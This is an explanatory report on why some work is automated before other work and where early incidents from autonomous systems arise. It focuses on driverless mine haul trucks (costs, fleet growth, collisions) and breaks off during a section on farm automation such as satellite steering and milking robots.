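# Which Work Is Automated First, and Where AI Agents Are Likely to Cause Early Incidents

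## What makes a job worth automating, and how that shapes risk

Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines or programs, spreads unevenly. Mining companies ran driverless haul trucks on their own roads years before freight companies ran driverless trucks on public highways, and large merchant ships still carry crews. Neither technical difficulty nor market size alone explains this order, since a ship in mid-ocean has little traffic to avoid and highways carry far more trucks than mines do. A similar unevenness is appearing among AI agents, which are AI models with tools for actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments.

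The order in which work is automated matters for safety because a system can cause accidents only where somebody runs it. An incident occurs when an autonomous system causes harm or takes a harmful step that nobody authorised. If costs and savings largely determine where machines and agents are used first, they also help determine where early incidents happen.

In this report, a niche is one kind of work in one setting, such as hauling ore on private mine roads. Autonomous operation means that a machine or program acts without a person approving or performing each step, though someone may supervise. The adoption order is the sequence in which niches move from human operation to routine autonomous operation.

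### Driving levels and remote control

The most familiar terms for degrees of automation come from road vehicles. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, defines six levels. They differ in who controls the vehicle's motion, who watches the road and responds to it, and who takes over when something fails.

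| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
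| 5: full | System | System | System | Any that a human driver could manage |

For an employer who hopes to save a driver's wage, the important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but the employer must still pay someone to stay ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 vehicle brings itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

A Level 4 system is meant to work only within its operating domain (the standard's term is "operational design domain"), which is the set of places, weather, traffic and tasks its makers intend it for. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a truck that collects parts at a sea port and takes them along one prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. A fairly modest system can reach Level 4 if its domain is this narrow.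 The standard covers only roads open to the public, which excludes closed mine roads, fields and shipping lanes, but its distinctions apply well enough there too.

SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a person brakes and steers in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person advises a vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. For example, if a driverless vehicle stops in front of a large object in its lane, a remote assistant might look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle still does the driving. Remote driving "is not driving automation" under the standard, so a vehicle may have no one in the cab and still not be automated. The distinction also affects wage costs, because a remote driver controls one vehicle at a time, while an assistant can look after many if they seldom need help.

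### The adoption condition

Whether a machine is worth automating comes down to a comparison, which for one machine over one year runs as follows:

labour saved + extra output > equipment + supervision + expected accident cost + (site infrastructure ÷ number of machines)

In symbols, L + Q > E + S + A + F/N. Supervision cost (S) is the pay of the people who monitor, correct and rescue the system. Expected accident cost (A) is the chance of each kind of accident times its cost to the operator, summed over all kinds. Site infrastructure (F) is the cost, expressed as a yearly charge, of whatever the site needs only once, regardless of how many machines use it.

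This example uses invented figures to show how the terms interact. A mine truck that runs around the clock needs at least four drivers on rotation, and removing them saves $600,000 a year. Each truck also adds $100,000 a year for supervision and $150,000 a year for equipment. The site system, which includes a radio network, maps and a control room, costs $1.5 million a year. Extra output and accidents are set at zero for now. With 50 trucks, each truck's share of the site system is $30,000, and the annual gain is $320,000 per truck. With five trucks, the share rises to $300,000 and the gain falls to $50,000.

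Rearranging the condition shows that automation pays only when N exceeds F ÷ (L + Q − E − S − A). In this example, the threshold is 1.5 million divided by 350,000, or about 4.3, so a mine needs at least five trucks. Adding an expected accident cost of $400,000 per truck makes the divisor negative, so no fleet of any size breaks even, and the large fleet loses $80,000 on every truck. A larger fleet spreads the fixed cost over more trucks, but it doesn't reduce the accident cost per truck.

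### Reapers and the threshold

The idea of a threshold comes from the history of farm machinery. Obed Hussey patented a mechanical reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick followed in 1834, but American farmers did not buy the machines in large numbers until the mid-1850s. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) recounts the economic historian Paul David's 1966 explanation that most farms had been too small for a reaper to pay. David offered this as an alternative to the usual explanation, which was that the Crimean War had driven up the price of wheat. In his account, farms grew as wheat moved to the Midwest, and railway building there raised the price of labour relative to the price of the machine, which lowered the acreage a farmer needed. The same thing happens in the truck example. If the wages saved rise from $600,000 to $700,000, the smallest fleet that pays falls from five trucks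 to four.

David was arguing against the economist Edwin Mansfield's 1961 model, in which people adopt an invention when they hear of it from someone who already has it. The share of adopters, P, grows in proportion to P(1 − P), which reflects the chance that a random meeting pairs a user with a non-user, and the result is an S-shaped curve. In this model, anyone who has not yet adopted is uninformed. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recalls assuming instead that farmers knew all about the reaper and differed in how much wheat they grew, so the late adopters were right to wait. Both accounts can produce the same curve, so the curve alone cannot show which is correct, but they imply different first adopters. On David's account, large operators with expensive labour should adopt first, and it matters little who heard about the invention earliest.

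Other researchers have challenged David's evidence. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, examined samples of McCormick's sales ledgers and found that joint buyers had taken 24 percent of the reapers in 1854 and 23 percent in 1859. Other owners cut their neighbours' grain for a fee. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, reported a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early purchasers. Olmstead also objected that David had treated the reaper as a finished machine from the start, when the models of the 1830s were heavy and unreliable. In his later account, David does list McCormick's improved design, patented in 1845, among the changes needed before smaller farms could adopt the reaper.

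The objections weaken the case for counting by farm more than they weaken the arithmetic. The result depends on how many machines or acres share the fixed cost, and these can have different owners. For example, at the invented prices above, two quarries with three trucks each would lose $150,000 per truck if they worked alone, but gain $100,000 per truck if they shared one site system. Counting across owners makes a large difference for software, which many firms can share at little extra cost.

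### The condition for AI

Two papers from 2026 apply the same comparison to AI. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that pays people to perform a task and can buy an AI system at any level of accuracy. W is the yearly wage bill, δ is the share of the work that AI could technically do, r is the fraction of that share the system takes over at the chosen accuracy, and κ is the cost of building and running the system. With AI, the firm pays W(1 − δr) + κ, so adopting AI saves money when δrW exceeds κ.

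In the model, κ climbs steeply as accuracy approaches perfection, because more data, longer training and larger models all bring diminishing returns. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the wage bill is $1 million and AI could do 60 percent of the work. A good system takes over 70 percent of that part, saving $420,000, and costs $150,000. A near-perfect one takes over all of it, saving $600,000, and costs $500,000. The firm gains $270,000 with the good system and only $100,000 with the near-perfect one, so it does better to choose the good system and keep some staff. Li and colleagues call this partial automation and argue that firms will often stay with it even after the technology matures. A radiology department might let a system narrow the possible findings to a short list and have a radiologist choose among them.

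They fitted the model to 420 vision tasks in 263 American occupations, using a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts to establish how accurately each task has to be done. In the model, firms acting alone would save money by automating about 11 percent of this work, measured by pay, and most of the saving would come from partial automation. The share rises sharply when one vendor serves every firm that performs a task, because the fixed cost is spread over all of them. The farmers in Olmstead's study who shared reapers spread the cost in the same way, on a smaller scale.

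This work builds on a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision models that developers adapt to new tasks. Li and colleagues report that the study found consistently diminishing returns across image-classification tasks, so computing costs rose sharply at very high accuracy. That finding applies only to computer vision at the time, and firms now increasingly start from general-purpose models that are already accurate enough for some tasks. The 2026 model also allows firms to automate part of a task, whereas older studies mostly treated automation as all or nothing. The 11 percent figure still covers only vision, and Li and colleagues expect a considerably larger share once language models are included.

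*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models supervision as a separate cost. In the model, a firm hands a task to AI when computing, including retries, plus human review and correction costs no more than having a person do the task. If an hour of work costs $50 and checking the AI's version takes twelve minutes, review costs $10 and computing must cost no more than $40. If checking takes the full hour, the firm saves nothing even if computing is free. Any fixed cost of fitting the system into the business must be recovered from later savings, which is F/N again.

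They also suggest why existing work should be automated first. A software company with a queue of support tickets already has the product, the customers and a standard for a satisfactory answer, while an entrepreneur building a new product with AI still has to find all three. The paper therefore distinguishes two margins: job losses in established activities, which come first, and job creation in new ones. Payroll data do not yet confirm this order. Through the first quarter of 2026, industries more exposed to language models showed no distinct pattern of job losses or job creation. Esposito and Zhang point out that their model predicts this result when adoption is gradual, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. For now, employment statistics are therefore a poor way to tell where AI agents are being adopted first.

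Both models assume that the AI's accepted output is as good as a person's, and neither includes the damage caused by errors the reviewer misses. That omission may be harmless for a support ticket, but in the invented truck example, this damage was the deciding factor.

### Labour, infrastructure and tasks

Three factors recur in explanations of the adoption order, and each corresponds to particular terms of the condition.

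Labour cost share is the part of a service's total cost that pays the people whom automation would replace. It determines L. The share matters as well as the total wage bill, because the accident term tends to grow with the value of the machine and its load, while wages do not. For example, a ship's crew might cost $2 million a year and its hull and cargo might be worth $400 million (these figures are also invented). If removing the crew raises the yearly chance of a total loss by half a percentage point, the expected loss rises by $2 million a year, which cancels the saving. Automating a haul truck with four drivers on rotation saves far more in wages for each dollar at risk.

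Complementary infrastructure is what must exist around a machine before it is profitable, such as mapped roads, networks, depots, software interfaces and rules. The standard example is again David's, from a 1990 article comparing computers with electric motors. The light bulb dates from 1879, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. As History News Network retells David's argument, a steam-powered factory had several storeys built around one huge engine, with drive belts that all ran at the same speed. Replacing the engine with a motor changed little, and owners had to rearrange the factory to get much out of electricity. Hybrid corn had similar requirements. David notes that the seed needed fertiliser, which meant tanks, and more water, which might mean new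 wells, and that farmers then had to suppress the weeds that thrived on both.

F/N can be large because the surroundings need a lot of work or because few machines share them. A third difficulty is that the firm that pays for improvements may not control the surroundings or keep all the benefit. A mining company owns the road and the network, sets the traffic rules, and keeps the whole benefit of improving them. A haulage firm on a public highway controls none of these and can't count on keeping the whole benefit. A maker of autonomous systems also has reason to begin with the domain that will repay the work of adapting to it. Seed companies faced a similar choice when they bred hybrid corn for one region at a time, and the economist Zvi Griliches expected them to begin where there was the most corn to plant.

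Task structure means how repetitive, separable, checkable and reversible a job's steps are. Economists usually trace the idea to Autor, Levy and Murnane, who in 2003 distinguished routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, from non-routine ones, which call for judgement or adaptation. Computers replaced people in routine tasks and mostly assisted them in non-routine ones. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so a task no longer needs explicit rules to be automated, but its structure still matters. Li and colleagues find that AI can replace more of the labour in tasks with few subtasks and low complexity. If the steps are separable, a firm can automate the easy ones first. Steps that are quick to check cost less to supervise, and mistakes cost less when they are easy to undo. Task structure therefore matters mainly through its effect on S and A, which also bear on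 safety.

These factors may help explain the differences between the mine, the highway and the ship. A mine pays high wages per truck, and one company controls the road and keeps the public out. Automating highway trucks would also save wages, but strangers share the road and no single firm can prepare it. A large ship spends much of its voyage on the open sea, away from other traffic, but its crew costs little compared with what an accident could destroy. So far this explanation only fits three cases, and it needs to be checked against each industry's fleet and cost figures before it deserves much confidence.

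### From adoption to risk exposure

Risk exposure is the expected harm in a niche. It equals the amount of autonomous activity times the rate of uncaught harmful errors times the average harm per error. Two hypothetical niches show why all three factors are necessary. In the first, programs take ten million steps a year, one step in 10,000 ends in an uncaught harmful error, and the average error costs $50. The result is 1,000 incidents and $50,000 of harm a year. In the second, machines carry out 10,000 operations a year with the same error rate, but the average error costs $5 million. The result is one incident and $5 million of harm a year, a hundred times as much as in the first niche. Ranking the niches by number of incidents would wrongly put the first one higher.

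Exposure resembles the accident term of the adoption condition, but it counts everyone's losses, while the accident term counts only what the operator expects to pay. The truck in the earlier example has an expected accident cost of $400,000. If $300,000 of that falls on other people who never recover it, the owner of 50 trucks gains $220,000 per truck and goes ahead with adoption, even though the owner and those other people together lose $80,000 per truck. Liability law and insurance narrow this gap where they work well, but elsewhere the accident term will not ensure that dangerous niches are automated last.

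When operators bear most of the losses, early niches should tend to have small average harms, because firms adopt automation first where they lose least from mistakes. Several of the features that make a niche cheap to automate also limit the damage. A fence around a site keeps cyclists out, so the machine doesn't have to cope with them and can't hit them. Low speeds allow simpler sensors and make collisions gentler. In software, automatic tests reduce reviewers' hours and catch errors before they do harm, and a saved earlier version lets the firm undo a bad change, which limits the harm to the firm and its customers.

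This tendency has limits. When automation makes a task cheaper, firms do more of it, and the total harm can be large even if each error does little. Human checking may also weaken just as firms come to rely on it. Li and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and others in which people put in less effort once they saw a confident AI prediction. Partial automation keeps people in the process, but inattentive reviewers may catch few of the remaining errors. And when many firms share one system to spread its fixed cost, a mistake that would once have stayed in a single company can appear in all of them at about the same time.

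Infrastructure is the clearest example of something that can make automation cheaper without making it safer. A fence around a mine lowers the cost of automation and contains failures, while a software interface only lowers the cost. An AI agent can start work in a company's systems at little expense because the accounts, connections and permissions already exist, but through those same connections it may reach a customer database that nobody has backed up.

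## Driverless haul trucks in mines

In an open-pit mine, dump trucks carry ore from the excavators to a crusher and waste rock to a dump, repeating the same few trips day and night. An autonomous haulage system runs these trucks without drivers, on roads closed to the public. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu (2026) says it launched the first commercial system in 2008, and its customers have since moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material with it. The trucks work at roughly Level 4 on SAE International's scale of driving automation, within an operating domain the mine has prepared for them.

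### How the system works

Mine staff first survey the roads, loading areas and dumps and enter them in a virtual model, which contains the lanes, intersections and speed limits for the trucks. They must update the model as digging changes the pit. Each truck follows its lane by satellite positioning and detects obstacles with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses).

A central computer sends each truck its next job over a radio network and controls which truck may use each piece of road. *鉱山合理化のためのダンプトラック自律運転システム* (Hamada and Saito, 2017) describes the system developed at Hitachi, which borrows a method called permission control from railways. According to Mining Magazine, the computer lets one vehicle at a time into each segment of road. A truck needs permission for the road ahead before it moves, and it stops if it loses contact with the network.

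People still drive other machines around the trucks. When *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* appeared in Australia's Mining Monthly, no manufacturer had automated loading, so an operator had to sit in the excavator. Others drive bulldozers, graders, light vehicles and the water carts that keep dust down. These vehicles broadcast their positions and carry a screen that shows where the trucks are about to go. The system also draws a safety zone around each vehicle, and a truck brakes if its path would cross one. Before entering an area, workers can lock the trucks out of it. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, a code of practice from the state regulator WorkSafe WA, warns that combining driverless and manned work can add risks that ordinary mining doesn't have.

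The trucks also need people to supply information that a driver would notice. At one Australian mine they could not detect that a road was wet, so staff had to set lower speed limits after rain. When a truck stopped for an object, somebody had to decide whether it could go on. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) quotes a controller who said each controller handled about 25 trucks on average and called the work relentless. It also cites a researcher who watched controllers go up to six hours without a break because nobody could take over.

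### What a mine saves and spends

Hamada and Saito note that haul trucks need more staff than any other part of an open pit. Pitts (2026), writing in the trade publication Skillings, reports that Freeport-McMoRan found other work for more than 200 truck drivers as it automated its Bagdad mine in Arizona. In August 2025 the mine had 33 driverless trucks and seven with drivers, which suggests about five drivers per truck. At that rate, 25 trucks need about 125 drivers, while five people could fill one controller's post around the clock. Technicians and the staff who maintain the virtual model add to the cost of supervision, but the savings on drivers would pay for quite a few of them. Freeport's payroll fell by less than this suggests, because the drivers moved to jobs such as operating shovels and supporting the new system.

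Mining companies have more to gain from driverless trucks at remote sites. In the Pilbara, an iron ore region in north-west Australia, they fly many workers in from distant cities, house them at the mine and pay them well for long stretches away from home. Replacing a driver there saves the cost of flights and housing as well as a high wage.

The trucks also work longer hours. Rio Tinto, one of the largest Pilbara producers, estimated that in 2018 each of its driverless trucks ran about 700 hours more than a conventional one, at about 15 percent lower cost. That is nearly two extra hours a day, which is plausible because the trucks don't stop for meals and shift changes. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports that mining companies typically cite productivity gains of 10 to 30 percent. All of these numbers come from operators. Manufacturers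 make similar promises. Hitachi's engineers, for example, expected lower fuel use, longer machine life and lower labour costs. Mines often rebuild their roads and improve dispatching when they automate, so part of the reported gain may come from changes that would also have helped human drivers.

Mining companies must weigh these savings against the cost of preparing the site. Bagdad widened its roads, upgraded its communications, built a command centre and set up an isolated zone for the driverless trucks. Decena (2022) reported that, at its South Flank iron ore mine, BHP planned to convert 41 haul trucks and about 180 other pieces of equipment, more than four for every truck. Hamada and Saito therefore expected the benefits to be greatest at large mines with many trucks. The mining company usually pays for the preparation itself, but it also keeps the savings.

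Whitehaven Coal ended its driverless truck trial at the Maules Creek mine in Australia and went back to drivers in early 2024. AMSJ's *Employer cancels driverless truck plan at coal mine* reports that the company's managing director said better access to labour had influenced the decision. This fits the adoption condition, because replacing drivers is worth more to a mine when labour is scarce. At another Whitehaven mine, Daunia, the driverless fleet produced less than the company had expected, according to Australia's Mining Monthly's *Automation disappoints for Whitehaven*.

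Anglo American studied automation for its Dawson coal mine when 23 of the mine's trucks were due for a major overhaul or replacement. It chose the overhaul, and a spokesperson told International Mining that the company would reconsider automation when it replaced the fleet in a few years. QMEB's *Central Queensland coal mine ditches driverless trucks* attributed the decision to poor economics. The age of a fleet can thus delay automation that might be profitable a few years later.

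### From the first fleets to 2026

In 2012, Fortescue, another Pilbara producer, became the first company to use Caterpillar's system commercially, according to Caterpillar (2026). Adoption remained slow for years. Robarts reports that by 2020, less than 1 percent of the world's main mobile mining machines were autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely operated. The reasons included high capital costs, poor connectivity, old equipment and doubtful returns at smaller mines.

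Growth since then has been much faster. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report a total of 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022. Later counts come from the market research firm GlobalData, as reported by S&P Global (2023) and Mining Technology, and in GlobalData's own *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

| Date | World | China | Australia | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
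| 2022 | 1,070 | Not given | 706 | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Nearly 1,600 | Not given | 975 | S&P Global |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 | Mining Technology |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 | Mining Technology |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | Not given | GlobalData |

Almost all of the latest growth was in China. The world total rose by 1,852 trucks between July 2025 and July 2026, and China added 1,753 of them. The rest of the world added 99, an increase of about 6 percent.

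In 2025 GlobalData expected the total number of autonomous haul trucks to come close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. Its count passed that level by July 2026, more than four years early. However, GlobalData includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have drivers. If more than 12 percent of the trucks in the 2026 count were only ready, fewer than 5,000 were running without drivers. A single mine can easily exceed that share. Construction Equipment's *Roy Hill Mine Reaches Full Autonomous Conversion* (2025) describes an Australian mine that had converted all 78 of its trucks but assigned only 60 to autonomous operation. The 2026 count still passed the forecast by GlobalData's own measure, since GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025 Industry Research* (2025) confirms that the 2025 count also included ready trucks.

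Company figures are consistent with this, although they measure different things. Komatsu announced in April 2026 that it had commissioned its 1,000th "ultra-class" autonomous truck. That total runs from 2008, so it may include retired trucks, and it excludes smaller models. EACON, a Chinese supplier of driving systems for many makes of truck, counts active vehicles. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 3,100 and gives the number of active driverless mining trucks in China as about 6,000. In July, however, International Mining's *EACON lists in Hong Kong and looks to accelerate innovation growth* (2026) gave EACON's total as over 2,500, possibly from older publicity material.

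EACON's estimate for China is more than 50 percent higher than GlobalData's, even though GlobalData includes trucks that are only ready for driverless operation. EACON claims 53 percent of the Chinese market, but its fleet would make up about 80 percent of the Chinese trucks in GlobalData's count. GlobalData tracks individual mines and may miss unpublicised fleets, while EACON relies on its own research and has an interest in showing a large market. Skillings (2026) also warns that an agreement by the Chinese manufacturer Tonly to supply 800 trucks in Xinjiang covers future deliveries, not trucks already at work.

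A count of trucks is also a poor measure of how much rock they move. The Komatsu truck that brought the total to 1,000 carries 290 tonnes, while the driverless trucks at China's Yimin coal mine carry up to 90. China's lead in hauling capacity is therefore probably smaller than its lead in number of trucks.

### Chinese coal mines

Driverless fleets have grown in China even though drivers there generally earn much less than those in the Pilbara, which suggests that high wages are not the only reason mines automate. Large fleets offset some of the difference in wages by spreading a site's fixed costs over more trucks. EACON had nine mines with more than 100 driverless trucks each in June 2026, and the largest had 566. The company has also made sites cheaper to prepare. It cut the minimum road width its trucks need by more than 20 percent and got them working over public 4G networks, which saves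 some mines the expense of a 5G network.

Revised coal mine safety rules, in force since February 2026, also encourage mines to install automated equipment. In June the National Mine Safety Administration told large mines to keep automating, and told mines with serious hazards or a record of major accidents to adopt "intelligent" systems. A mine may therefore automate to satisfy its regulator even if it would save little on wages.

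Investors are also helping to pay for the growth. EACON lost 188.8 million yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 548.8 million yuan. Its sales covered the direct cost of its products, but not its research and other expenses. Part of the growth may therefore depend on prices that are too low for suppliers to sustain.

Unlike the driverless trucks at most mines, Yimin's 100 battery-electric trucks have no cab. This saves the cost of a cab and keeps people out of a site where the trucks must work at minus 40 degrees Celsius. But nobody can climb into a stranded truck and drive it away, so the mine depends more on its network and on remote recovery.

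### Underground, small and mixed sites

Underground mines are harder to automate because tunnels change as mining advances, visibility is poor and machines have little room to pass one another. Operators there often automate only part of a loader's cycle and have a person control the rest remotely. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues counted 183 installations of automated mining equipment worldwide up to 2022, and semi-autonomous underground loaders were among the most common. In Canada, 62 percent of the installations were underground.

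Small sites have fewer trucks over which to spread the fixed costs, so some suppliers fit their systems to existing trucks to save quarries from having to buy a new fleet. Pronto, an American supplier, agreed to equip more than 100 trucks over three years at sites around the world owned by the building-materials company Heidelberg Materials. Gehm (2025), in *AUTONOMOUS QUARRY HAULAGE in high demand*, reports that quarry operators in Texas were also testing Pronto's system on small Komatsu trucks. Many quarries can use the same supplier's software, but each must still prepare its own roads.

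Mines with several makes of truck used to have to either replace some of them or run separate driverless systems. Roy Hill avoided this with a system from the Swedish company Epiroc that works on two makes. EACON's first Australian project, at a gold mine near Kalgoorlie, is much smaller. It began with six converted Komatsu trucks, which work only the day shift, according to Skillings.

In China, EACON has also moved from coal to metal mines, where extraction is more complicated. In May 2026 it deployed 60 trucks at the Julong copper mine in Tibet, more than 5,000 metres above sea level.

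### Collisions and near misses

Much of the public evidence on accidents comes from Western Australia, where the regulator publishes summaries of mining incidents. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 incidents involving autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In the largest group, 18 cases, somebody drove a vehicle into a truck's assigned path and made it brake, and in seven of these the two collided. In ten other cases, trucks lost their grip on wet roads. The summaries are meant to alert the industry, so they are a good guide to what can go wrong but cannot be used to calculate an accident rate.

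The best-known collision happened in August 2014 at Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a controller sent a driverless truck around a loop to line it up under an excavator. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told the people driving nearby. It was night, and a water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the trucks but did not realise that this one was about to turn. The truck was moving at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The regulator criticised how the mine planned and released new roads, and did not list a broken part among the causes.

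More on-screen warnings would not fully solve the problem. In another of the 53 cases, a driver was looking at the screen between the front seats when the vehicle's safety zone crossed a truck's lane, and the two vehicles stopped about four metres apart. In a third, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than ten metres in front of a truck and carried on. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, and they point out that taking the same risk on a wet road could kill someone.

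Two driverless trucks collided on a wet road at Jimblebar in March 2019. An empty truck travelling at about 14 km/h slid into the path of a loaded one going 27 km/h. According to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, BHP told the regulator that it had not slowed the fleet because the storm arrived so suddenly, and the regulator ordered improvements. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* notes that the state's 2015 code gave little guidance on heavy rain beyond suspending work in bad weather. A human driver on the same ramp would have felt the wheels slip and could have warned the others by radio.

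Network failures can cause incidents even though losing the network makes the trucks stop. The incidents tend to happen when the trucks start again. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a truck stopped while reversing when it lost its connection. Press accounts say that after the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it, and the truck stayed where it was but then reversed into the parked truck anyway. The regulator's one-sentence summary gives no cause. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, denied that the autonomous system had failed, as CIO reported, and the company stressed that no people or manned vehicles were involved. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt the denial and conclude that some kind of communications error probably occurred.

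A similar incident occurred at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. An excavator operator left the cab during a network outage and was on the way back when the network returned. A truck that had been waiting to load then reversed into the excavator, without injuring the operator. The state's chief inspector of coal mines found no defect in the equipment.

Workers can misjudge whether a stopped driverless truck is about to restart, as happened in a near miss in December 2019. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how two trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed. Staff assumed that the trucks had lost their connection and sent two workers to drive them away. The trucks were still connected, but had stopped because other vehicles nearby had dropped off the network and the system was keeping safety zones around those vehicles. When staff switched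 off the last of those vehicles, its safety zone disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous job. They sounded their horns twice and drove forward as the workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other stepped out of the way.

### Which hazards fell, and who still gets hurt

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) compares manual and driverless trucks at a single mine, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify as Jimblebar. It classifies 998 incidents from the financial years 2014 to 2018, while the mine was switching to driverless trucks. Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million driving hours, only about 10 percent fewer than the 968 for manual trucks. Converting the study's counts into rates reveals much larger changes within these totals.

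| Incidents per million driving hours | Manual | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries | 233 | 6 |
| Contact between the truck and another machine | 231 | 64 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 127 | 0 |
| Slides or departures from the lane | 34 | 381 |
| Alerts for a possible collision | None listed | 271 |

Most of the injuries that disappeared were to drivers' backs, necks and shoulders, caused by rough roads and heavy loads dropping into the truck. Removing the driver prevented these injuries, regardless of how well the trucks drove. Central control also improved the driving and eliminated disputes over right of way between trucks. The most common hazard changed from inattentive drivers to wet or slippery roads. Hazards that had hardly mattered before, such as lost communications and piles of earth missing from the virtual model, began to cause incidents.

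Part of the rise in lane departures may come from better records. An autonomous system can log every time a truck leaves its lane, while a driver who drifts briefly to one side has little reason to report it. Other driverless incidents were harder to find because staff had filed many of them under financial loss instead of safety.

The incident rate for the whole site fell by 91 percent over the period, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite as evidence that automation made the mine safer. Nearly all of the fall came in the final year, when the rate dropped from 540 to 51. Pascoe and colleagues attribute it to longer truck hours and fewer incidents, but such a sudden change could also reflect a change in how incidents were reported. The fall in injuries is more convincing evidence of improved safety. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenfold difference in collision near misses between its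 autonomous and manual sites.

This record does not support a claim that autonomous trucks have injured nobody. The Western Australian regulator reported that the water cart driver suffered minor injuries in the 2014 collision, although BHP maintained that nobody was hurt, as PACE Today's *The be all and end all?* records. A company could still claim that no truck has injured anyone by malfunctioning, and the 2014 collision would not disprove it. But that claim excludes the usual kind of accident, in which each machine works as designed and the people around it expect it to do something else.

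Pascoe and colleagues also found three injuries to people working on the driverless trucks at Jimblebar. One person hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was injured when a truck's retarder, a kind of brake, engaged suddenly during a test, and a technician was injured by touching a lidar unit that looked still but was spinning. Only the last two injuries have much to do with autonomy. None of the incidents described here killed anyone. Western Australia had five fatal haul truck accidents between 2000 and 2012, when nearly all of its trucks had drivers, but this comparison doesn't show how much safer driverless trucks are because it doesn't account for the hours each fleet drove.

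## Tractors, milking robots and harvesters

Farmers control their fields much as mining companies control their pits. The land is private, few strangers cross it, and the owner decides when the machines run. Yet farm work has been automated unevenly. Satellites guide tractors across most of America's row-crop land, and robots milk many of northern Europe's cows. But only a few hundred tractors are known to work with nobody in the cab, and people still pick strawberries by hand.

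### Steering by satellite

Guided steering assists the driver but does not make the tractor autonomous. A receiver on the tractor calculates its position from navigation satellite signals, and a correction signal from a nearby fixed station can reduce the error to a few centimetres. A controller then turns the wheels to keep the tractor on parallel lines across the field, while the driver stays in the seat and watches the tool behind.

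Automatic steering has spread further than any other automation described here. According to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, farmers used it on 5.3 percent of corn acres in 2001 and 58 percent in 2016. The service's estimates for 2019 were 72.9 percent of sorghum acres and 64.5 percent of cotton acres. Its *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology* counts farms instead of acres, and reports that 52 percent of midsize farms and 70 percent of large crop farms used automatic steering in 2023. Paul David's threshold would predict this difference between farm sizes.

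Guided steering saves hardly any wages, because the driver stays in the cab. It makes passes straighter, which wastes less seed, fertiliser and fuel, and drivers tire less quickly. It also adds almost nothing to the cost of supervision or accidents, and it uses satellites that are already in orbit. Ranking farm jobs only by the wages a machine could save would have put steering near the bottom.

### Milking robots

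A milking robot is a stall with a robotic arm. A cow enters when she chooses, usually for the feed it dispenses. The system identifies her from a tag, and the arm finds her teats with a camera or laser, cleans them and attaches the milking cups. Sensors check the milk, and the system alerts the farmer if something looks wrong or if a cow has stayed away too long. The robot counts as autonomous even though the farmer is on call all night.

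Dutch farms installed the first commercial milking robots in 1992. The robots are now common in the Netherlands and Scandinavia but still unusual in the United States, where herds are much larger. A typical northern European herd has between a few dozen cows and a little over a hundred, while most American milk comes from herds of at least 1,000. Wages differ much less and are unlikely to explain the difference in adoption on their own, because labour is expensive in both regions by world standards.

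Large mines automated before small ones, but milking robots offer large farms little economy of scale. One robot can milk only about 60 cows, so a farm with fifty times as many cows needs about fifty times as many robots. Large farms get their economies of scale from rotary parlours, which are turning platforms that carry cows past a few workers.

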